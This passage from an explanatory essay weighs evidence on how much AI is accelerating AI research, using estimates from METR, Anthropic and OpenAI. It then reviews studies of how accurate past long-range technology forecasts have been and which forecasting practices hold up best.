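To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Even if AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as the staff reported, and had given them no gain in early 2025, productivity would have risen by about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The loop would then have about 60% of the strength it needs.

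A loop that can't sustain itself can still matter a great deal. At a strength of 0.6, each improvement leads to further improvements worth 60% of the first, then 36%, and so on. If staff and computing keep growing steadily, progress eventually settles at up to

1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5

times the pace it would have without AI's help. An average of 9% over 16 points may also hide a rise, since Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing. Two of them wrote in METR (2026) that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a loop may pass the threshold before anyone can see progress speeding up.

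Naam thinks the loop is weaker and would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. He relies partly on OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Without human help, OpenAI's models completed 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks they could complete 80% of the time would take a person about 15 minutes, compared with three hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. If a model has an independent 86% chance of completing each short task, it will complete ten in a row only 22% of the time.

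As Naam says, the comparison is uneven because the tasks differ. OpenAI's data also stop in July. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which median daily spending on AI agents per OpenAI researcher then rose from about $150 to about $600 by late August. He guesses that staff had just received the model that became Astra. Higher spending shows that researchers used AI more, not that it helped them more, but it suggests that July's results may already be out of date.

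Research may also become harder as the easy improvements run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks only the apples it can reach. METR tested this with a contest to train a small language model faster. People had already made the training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder reports that six AI models, each allowed to spend up to $10,000, made only small further gains.

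The main evidence against these long timelines is METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had almost doubled in speed. It contradicts one of Naam's arguments, that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to three times the earlier speed and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. This fits Lifland and colleagues' estimate that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast.

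METR's central estimate is a speed-up of 1.7 times. If that lasted, it would correspond to a loop strength of about 0.4 on the scale where 1 is the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' model. This is below the threshold but above Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2, which would give a speed-up of at most 1.25 times. The bottom of METR's range would fit Naam's view. These figures assume that the loop has had time to take full effect, which it probably has not, so its true strength could be higher.

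METR's estimate warrants care because the index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's redactions also make the estimate hard to verify, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR called this very weak evidence. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already warned that such surveys are hard to calibrate.

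Anthropic's chart, which Naam reproduces, shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none entirely by itself. The sceptics' claim that AI can't yet replace AI researchers therefore still held in 2026, but the stronger claim that AI barely speeds them up probably did not.

### Facts, definitions and changed dates

Some of the distance between early and late dates disappears once the events are set side by side.

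| Forecaster | Event | Original date | Later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | AI that transforms the world | Early 2050s | 2040, given in 2022 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | Nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost | Under 1% by 2043 | None known |
| Erdil, 2025 | All remote work | About 2045 | None known |
| Karpathy, 2025 | AGI, with lasting memory and other missing abilities | About 2035 | None known |
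| Lifland, August 2026 | AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers | About 2030 | 2027, given in November 2026 |

Lifland could be right, and so could Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, because AI might take over AI research in 2027 and still lack the robots, chips and electricity to do most of the world's physical work in 2043. Some people set a much lower bar for AGI. Noahpinion considers it "certainly here" and observes that the world remains much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor would regard this lack of change as evidence for their view of adoption.

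Forecasters would still disagree about facts even if they agreed on a definition of AGI. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* compares Erdil's forecast of 2045 with Amodei's statement in early 2025 that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Such AI could presumably do most remote work, so at least one of them is wrong about how fast AI will become reliable and cheap. Forecasters also disagree about whether better software needs more hardware and whether AI can acquire judgement without long experience of real work.

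Few of the forecasters who argued for slow progress have published new dates since METR's November report. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up its own development by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's central estimate is well above that. Naam wrote in September that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he "could well be next".

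## How accurate are long-range technology forecasts in general?

Most AGI forecasts have not yet reached their target dates, but many forecasts of other technologies, made over decades, have. In two studies that scored large sets of these forecasts, between a third and a half came true at about the right time, though the share depends a great deal on who judges them.

### Mullins's 423 forecasts

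Open Philanthropy commissioned a study from the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology to learn how far it could trust long-range forecasts when choosing what to support. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) drew on 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including the 1964 RAND survey, *The Limits to Growth*, two NASA studies and the first report of the UN's climate panel. The forecasts look at least ten years ahead and cover population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources as well as technology.

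Mullins's team found 769 forecasts and considered 761 of them precise enough to check. For each one, a researcher looked for at least two independent sources showing whether the event had happened and when, and a senior analyst reviewed the result. The team verified 435 forecasts, accepting a single authoritative source for about 15% of them. It ran out of time or lacked good information for the rest, so the results may not hold for forecasts that are harder to check. Mullins also dropped 12 verified forecasts whose dates were wrong by more than 23 years, which left 423.

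A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000, for example, succeeded if the event happened in any year from 1997 to 2003. By this rule, 152 of the 423 forecasts (36%) succeeded. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
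| Extending a numerical trend | 78 | 49% |
| Extending a trend without numbers | 36 | 42% |
| Models | 107 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 31% |
| Asking experts | 58 | 17% |

Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every method was better than guessing. The figures don't support this for experts, who succeeded only 17% of the time. The statistical test checked whether a method was clearly worse than guessing. With 58 forecasts, a gap of four percentage points could easily be chance, so a method could pass the test without being better than a guess.

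The experts' low score is also weak evidence about experts in general, because all but one of their forecasts came from the RAND survey. About half of the forecasts based on numerical trends came from a UN study of urban and rural population, which changes slowly. Trend-based forecasts may have scored well partly because they covered easier subjects.

Accuracy varied by subject. About 41% of forecasts about population and 37% of those about technology succeeded, compared with fewer than 20% of those about the economy.

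### Does accuracy fall with distance?

Mullins found no significant difference between forecasts for ten years ahead and forecasts for more than 20. But the 30% rule gives a longer forecast a wider target. For a forecast t years ahead, Mullins took the chance that a random guess would succeed as the width of the target divided by 59 years, the longest period in which an event could fall:

(1 + 0.6t)/59

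This gives 12% for a ten-year forecast and 32% for a 30-year one.

| Forecast period | Succeeded | Chance for a random guess |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 34% | 13–22% |
| More than 20 years | 37% | 23–38% |

The ten-year forecasts therefore did almost three times as well as guessing, while those for more than 20 years did only slightly better than guessing. This comparison is rough. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, is not convinced by Mullins's model of a random guess, and the choice of 59 years is fairly arbitrary. Still, the result fits earlier work by the same consultancy, which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter-range ones.

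The psychologist Philip Tetlock reached a similar result for politics and economics. In his best-known study, experts' forecasts for three to five years ahead were closer to chance than their forecasts for one or two years. Muehlhauser found the drop smaller than he had assumed from the common claim that the study proves forecasting becomes useless after five years.

Mullins also reports that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too late as too early. This finding covers only the 236 events that had happened, since the others have no date to compare with the forecast. Many of the 187 forecasts that had not come true were presumably too early, if the events ever happen, so the full set probably leans towards optimism. The same restriction makes the experts look too cautious. The 19 events they predicted that did happen came on average six years sooner than predicted, but most of the events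 they predicted had not happened.

### Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges from industry and universities rate these predictions. The scale ran from 1 ("Bingo") for a remarkable prediction that had come true to 5 ("What?") for one that made the judge wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A 3 meant the innovation had not happened yet but still might.

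About 45% of the forecasts evaluated in Muehlhauser (2016), *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, counted as accurate, meaning that their average rating was 2 or better. The judges gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts direct to the home. They gave some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

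About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were accurate, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. Albright asks whether steady trends such as Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, made computing easier to predict. That seems likely, because a business that could not afford a computer in 1967 only had to wait for the price to fall, while human hibernation needed a discovery in biology. But companies were already using computers in 1967, so some of the successful forecasts may have been easy. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts at the time how likely each innovation seemed, so there is no way to tell whether they were easy.

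The good score for computing forecasts doesn't necessarily mean that AGI forecasts will be as accurate, even though AGI would run on computers. Kahn and Wiener's best computing forecasts were about the spread of machines that already worked, whereas there was no working AGI that could become cheaper and spread in the same way.

Kahn and Wiener also considered "electronic prying into the human brain" probable within 33 years, and thought control less likely, according to *The Shape of Tomorrow*, Time's review of their book. By 2000, researchers could use scanners to see which parts of the brain became active during a task, which arguably counts as prying. They couldn't read a person's thoughts, so whether the forecast came true depends on how much the prying had to reveal.

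Kahn and Wiener were very confident. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, in which a "great likelihood" means a 65–90% chance. Even at 65%, someone who agreed with 90 of the estimates would expect at least 58 innovations, well above 45.

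He thinks the stronger reading, that Kahn and Wiener expected 90–95 of the 100 to happen, is more likely because their book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations. They would have accepted an even bet on these, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If they considered the main list more likely than that, they must have given each of its items a chance above 83%.

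Suppose they gave each of the 100 innovations a 90% chance. With 45 successes, their average Brier score would be

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. In laboratory studies of general knowledge, untrained people who say they are 90% sure are usually right 70–80% of the time. On the stronger reading, Kahn and Wiener were far more overconfident than that.

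### Futurists who grade themselves

The futurist Andy Hines tried to grade Kahn and Wiener's list strictly, and concluded that 49% of the innovations had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% were close. Counting the near misses would raise the score to 74% on the same evidence. Hines's strict result is close to that of Albright's panel. Mullins found a success rate of 37.5% for 32 forecasts from the same book.

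Hines graded his own forecasts higher than other futurists did. In 1997 he and two colleagues published 107 forecasts for 2025. He graded their progress in 2009 in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, and more than a dozen other professional futurists graded them too. On a five-point scale, his grades averaged 4.05 and theirs 3.42. The gap was widest for two forecasts, one about managing the environment worldwide and one about objects that respond to their surroundings. Hines gave that pair 4.50 and the others 3.04.

 

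Hines reported that 66% of the forecasts were "on track" and compared this with a 68% success rate for 34 forecasts from a 1967 issue of *The Futurist*, graded by Edward Cornish, the magazine's former editor. But Cornish was judging outcomes, while Hines's "on track" ratings in 2009 were themselves forecasts about 2025, and only four of the 107 developments had already happened. One forecast he rated on track was that energy use per person in rich countries would fall to 66% of its 1990 level, although he noted that trends at the time would not achieve this. Two others were that ships would bring Antarctic icebergs to dry regions and that fuel cells would become a predominant source of electricity. Neither had happened by the end of 2025.

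The last of the 107 forecasts was that brain prostheses would be a practical application of brain technology. Implants such as T15's fulfil this forecast if we interpret it generously, but most are available only in trials.

Ray Kurzweil gave his own predictions a higher score than any of these. According to Hines, Kurzweil judged 78% of them right and 3% wrong. When Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to judge Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, they rated fewer than half true. Many of the predictions said that something would be common or routine, words that judges can interpret differently.

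### Why long-range forecasts miss

People who expect a technology to succeed are more likely to spend their careers on it, and they supply most of the expert forecasts. AI Impacts estimates that this moves the median date for AI about two decades earlier. That may be too high, since the gap between AGI conference participants and highly cited scientists was only ten years. But both groups work on AI, so both may be more optimistic than equally informed outsiders.

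Publicity and funding also favour early dates, because a breakthrough due in five years attracts more journalists and investors than one due in 50. AI Impacts estimates, by judgement rather than measurement, that such incentives make public statements less than a decade more optimistic than survey answers. Forecasters usually face little penalty for being wrong. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people behind the best-known long-range studies, or their funders, ever went back to check the results.

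Neither bias justifies adding a fixed number of years to every AI forecast. Researchers surveyed since 2016 have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, so adding years to a recent forecast because older ones were too optimistic could make it less accurate.

The Maes-Garreau law is the claim that people predict a technology will arrive just before they expect to die. Armstrong and Sotala's data did not fit this pattern, and AI Impacts concludes that it probably has no substantial effect on predictions of human-level AI.

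Vague wording makes errors hard to detect. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data store with "wide access" would arrive between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser notes that this came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users. In the same survey, experts forecast that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984. Mullins points out that the bazooka dates from 1942, so the experts probably meant something else. Even after the team removed the vaguest forecasts, 41% of those it verified needed at least moderate interpretation.

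Forecasters also confuse a working demonstration with wide use. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not. Kahn and Wiener's forecast of nuclear explosives for mining failed in the same way. The United States had already tested a nuclear explosion for digging in 1962, and it worked, but the radioactive fallout made ordinary use unacceptable.

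*Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on wide reading rather than a count, says futurists are fairly good at judging what will be technically possible, but too optimistic about dates and poor at predicting which working prototypes will become popular products. Intel's and Facebook's forecasts of brain control fit this description. Researchers had shown that a computer could pick up some brain signals, and the forecasters assumed that a product for healthy people would follow within years.

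### Three quantities, two of them unknown

A date for AGI depends on how much computing power will be available, how quickly researchers' understanding of intelligence and algorithms will improve, and how much computing power an AGI would need at each level of understanding. If C(t) is the computing power available in year t, K(t) is the level of understanding and R(K) is the computing power needed at that level, AGI becomes possible in the first year when

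C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Forecasters can extend a graph of computing power. They have much less evidence for predicting how well engineers will understand intelligence, and almost none for predicting how much computing it will require. Moravec predicted the growth of computing power well and used the brain to estimate the requirement, but the brain shows only that one design works with that much computing. Engineers might need far less or far more, depending on how well they understand intelligence.

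The effect of uncertainty about R on the date depends on how fast computing grows. Suppose R is uncertain by a factor of a million, or about 20 doublings. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that uncertainty alone spreads the possible dates over 30 years. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, as Epoch AI's figures suggest it recently has, the spread is only about six years. The argument was therefore stronger in 1988 than it is now, and will become stronger again if growth slows.

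Forecasters today also know something about K, because they can measure how much less computing a given result needs each year. But they measure this on tasks that AI can already do, and the abilities it still lacks may improve at a different rate. Forecasters need evidence about R, as well as a graph of computing power, to justify a narrow range of dates for AGI. AGI isn't necessarily far away, since R could turn out to be low.

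### Which practices does the evidence favour?

Forecasts based on numerical trends have the best record. They had a 49% success rate overall, and NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which was based on such trends, got 19 of 28 forecasts right. Muehlhauser cautions that such studies can't show that the method caused the accuracy, because forecasters weren't randomly assigned to methods. Extrapolating a trend also predicts only the quantity on the graph. Forecasters can use it to estimate a date for a million electrodes or a 100-hour time horizon, but they need a further argument to connect either of these to a useful product or to AGI.

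Tetlock's results, the earlier study of technology forecasts and the comparison with random guesses above make a fairly good case for short forecast periods. Someone forecasting AGI in 2045 can't shorten the wait, but can add predictions for the next year or two that would come true only if the longer forecast were on course.

Explicit probabilities help mainly by making mistakes visible. If Kahn and Wiener had written "90%" beside each innovation, readers would not have to infer their confidence from a remark about betting. Probabilities also let forecasters practise on questions that resolve quickly and learn whether the events they rate at 90% happen nine times in ten. *Futurism's Track Record* recommends such training, along with wide ranges for dates and numerical models whose parts other people can challenge separately.

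Regular revision has the least direct support, because Mullins and Albright scored forecasts as first published and did not test whether later versions were better. It should help in principle, since the forecaster can use new evidence and is predicting less far ahead. But revision can hide a poor record if each new date replaces the old one. I. J. Good's four forecasts are useful today because Muehlhauser could find all of them and see how his predicted date had moved.
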